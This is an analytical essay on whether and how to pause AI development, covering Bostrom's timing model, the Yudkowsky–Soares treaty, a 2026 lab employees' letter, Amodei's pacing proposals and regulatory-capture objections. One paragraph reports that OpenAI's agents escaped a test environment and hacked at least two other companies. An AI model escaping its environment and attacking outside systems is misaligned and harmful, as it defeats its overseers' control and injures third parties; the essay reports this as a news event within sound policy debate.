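*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) looks at lost income instead of lost lives. It extends another of Charles Jones's models, in which AI makes people much richer but carries a 1% risk of extinction every year that it runs. Each year of pause lowers that yearly risk by about 10%. The best pause was five years in one case, which reduced the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which reduced it to 0.27%. In many other cases it was best not to pause, although Houlden later found a coding error that had hidden some worthwhile pauses. The best pause was longer for people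 who gave the future more weight.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that living people want not only long and pleasant lives for themselves but also for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two might roughly cancel out. He left the wish for humanity to continue for another analysis.

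Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations who counted only themselves should have risked everything for any slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that most government spending goes to people now alive, so his assumption is closer to how governments behave than one that counts all possible future people equally. But few voters would be indifferent to extinction, even if they rarely think about the distant future.

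People willing to give up a little of their own life expectancy for future generations can wait much longer before launch. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people who think only of themselves is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Most people would probably accept that trade if they believed the numbers.

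The 1,400 years may not go to everyone. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received them, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy bears the risk and gets the benefit, but a superintelligence could kill people who would never have received the treatment.

Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. He suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, though new treatments would still need to pass trials and then reach billions of people.

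### A long halt, a letter and a speed limit

Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to ban advanced AI development, the large computing facilities it needs, and research into better algorithms. Their proposed *If Anyone Builds It* treaty has no end date. *Article XIV* provides for a review conference every three years, but every member must agree to any amendment. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of people genetically engineered to be far more intelligent than anyone alive.

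The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for much less. They requested only the tools for a slowdown and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

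Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He later said AI developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

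Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, so "even an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's case for a late pause.

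On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and outside audits
- independent evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits on AI that improves AI
- a way to control the pace of the leading companies

The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

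Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

### How much time the proposals would gain

A wait of 60 to 90 days for every generation of models would add up to 8 to 12 months over four generations. Gaining two years would take between 8 and 12 generations. The real gain would be smaller, because staff could keep working on the next model with the help of older ones. Without allowing for that, Anthropic's 14 days would gain eight weeks over four generations.

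The 27-year programme of research and decisions needs far more time than that. Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 12 years away, which leaves the programme 15 years short. The table shows how delaying transformative AI changes the chance of finishing in time, under Ord's forecast and under Daniel Kokotajlo's spring forecast. It assumes that work continues throughout the delay and that every possible arrival date becomes later by the same amount. The shorter programme consists of adopting a rule that needs no further research, and it takes as long as the EU's AI Act did.

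| Years gained | 5.3-year rule: Ord | 5.3-year rule: Kokotajlo | 27-year programme: Ord | 27-year programme: Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 31% | 9% |
| 1 | 83% | 48% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 35% |

An extra year or two helps a government that already knows what rule it wants, especially if AI is close, but does almost nothing for a programme that needs decades. Only something like the halt Yudkowsky and Soares propose could gain that much time, and even they doubt that extra time alone would be enough.

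The delay may not have to cover the whole shortfall, since AI could speed up part of the safety research. But under Amodei's plan, the wait that slows the development of new models could also keep safety researchers from using the newest ones. A law could exempt safety work, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work.

Imposing a delay also takes time. Under Ord's forecast, a treaty that takes 12 years has only even odds of arriving in time. The letter gains no time directly, but having ways to check what is happening in data centres ready in advance could shorten treaty negotiations by years. Companies could start sooner by agreeing among themselves. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal in which the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the leading developers to set up a shared pacing framework immediately.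 Amodei warns that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to make or enforce rules in its own interest. A large company can afford audits and evaluators that would ruin a small competitor, so strict rules may protect the companies that ask for them.

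The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic is one of the leaders in the race it wants to slow, and Amodei presents a coordinated slowdown as a way for developers to do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes the opposite position and supports regulation, but he also asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

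Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before, and offers the company's own delays as a sign of good faith, but two weeks is a modest sacrifice. A better reply is that a waiting period can hurt the leader most. If a company is three months ahead and must wait 90 days, rivals that are building on older models and do not have to wait could catch up. The audits are more likely to shut out small companies. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by applying the rules only to the most capable models and choosing the evaluators themselves.

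Sacks thinks worried developers should slow down voluntarily. He prefers product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, to a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability works well for faulty software or a hacked database, and it leaves companies free to find the cheapest precautions. But it cannot deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Voluntary restraint is also difficult because each company fears slowing down alone, as the employees' letter describes.

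### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If it binds only some countries, the work may move to less careful ones. An exemption for national security could shift research from civilian companies to armed forces, where outsiders would see less of it.

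Some readers thought this list unfair because many of the items describe failed pauses, which are no argument against a successful one. They have a point, but a planner deciding whether to attempt a pause has to allow for the chance of failure. If a well-run pause would lower the risk from 20% to 10%, and a botched one would raise it to 25%, the attempt lowers the overall risk only if its chance of success is better than one in three.

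A pause can also lead to a sudden jump when it ends. If the computing power available for the largest training runs triples every year and companies keep buying chips during a two-year pause, the first model afterwards could use nine times as much as the last one before it. Researchers would have had no chance to study models in between. Limiting chips and algorithm research as well, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would prevent this but require much more intrusive enforcement.

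Bostrom fears that such enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism. One reader replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that large data centres are no harder to control. This reply is fairly convincing while dangerous AI needs large data centres. If hardware and algorithms keep improving, dangerous systems may eventually run on ordinary computers, and inspectors would then have to watch far more people.

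The opposite danger is that a temporary halt never ends. Bostrom points out that leaders are seldom very old or very ill, so each new group may have its own reasons to wait a little longer. Under the proposed treaty, a single country could block any amendment to relax the ban. A halt that expired unless its members renewed it would be easier to end, but every renewal would give a country that wanted to race ahead a chance to leave.
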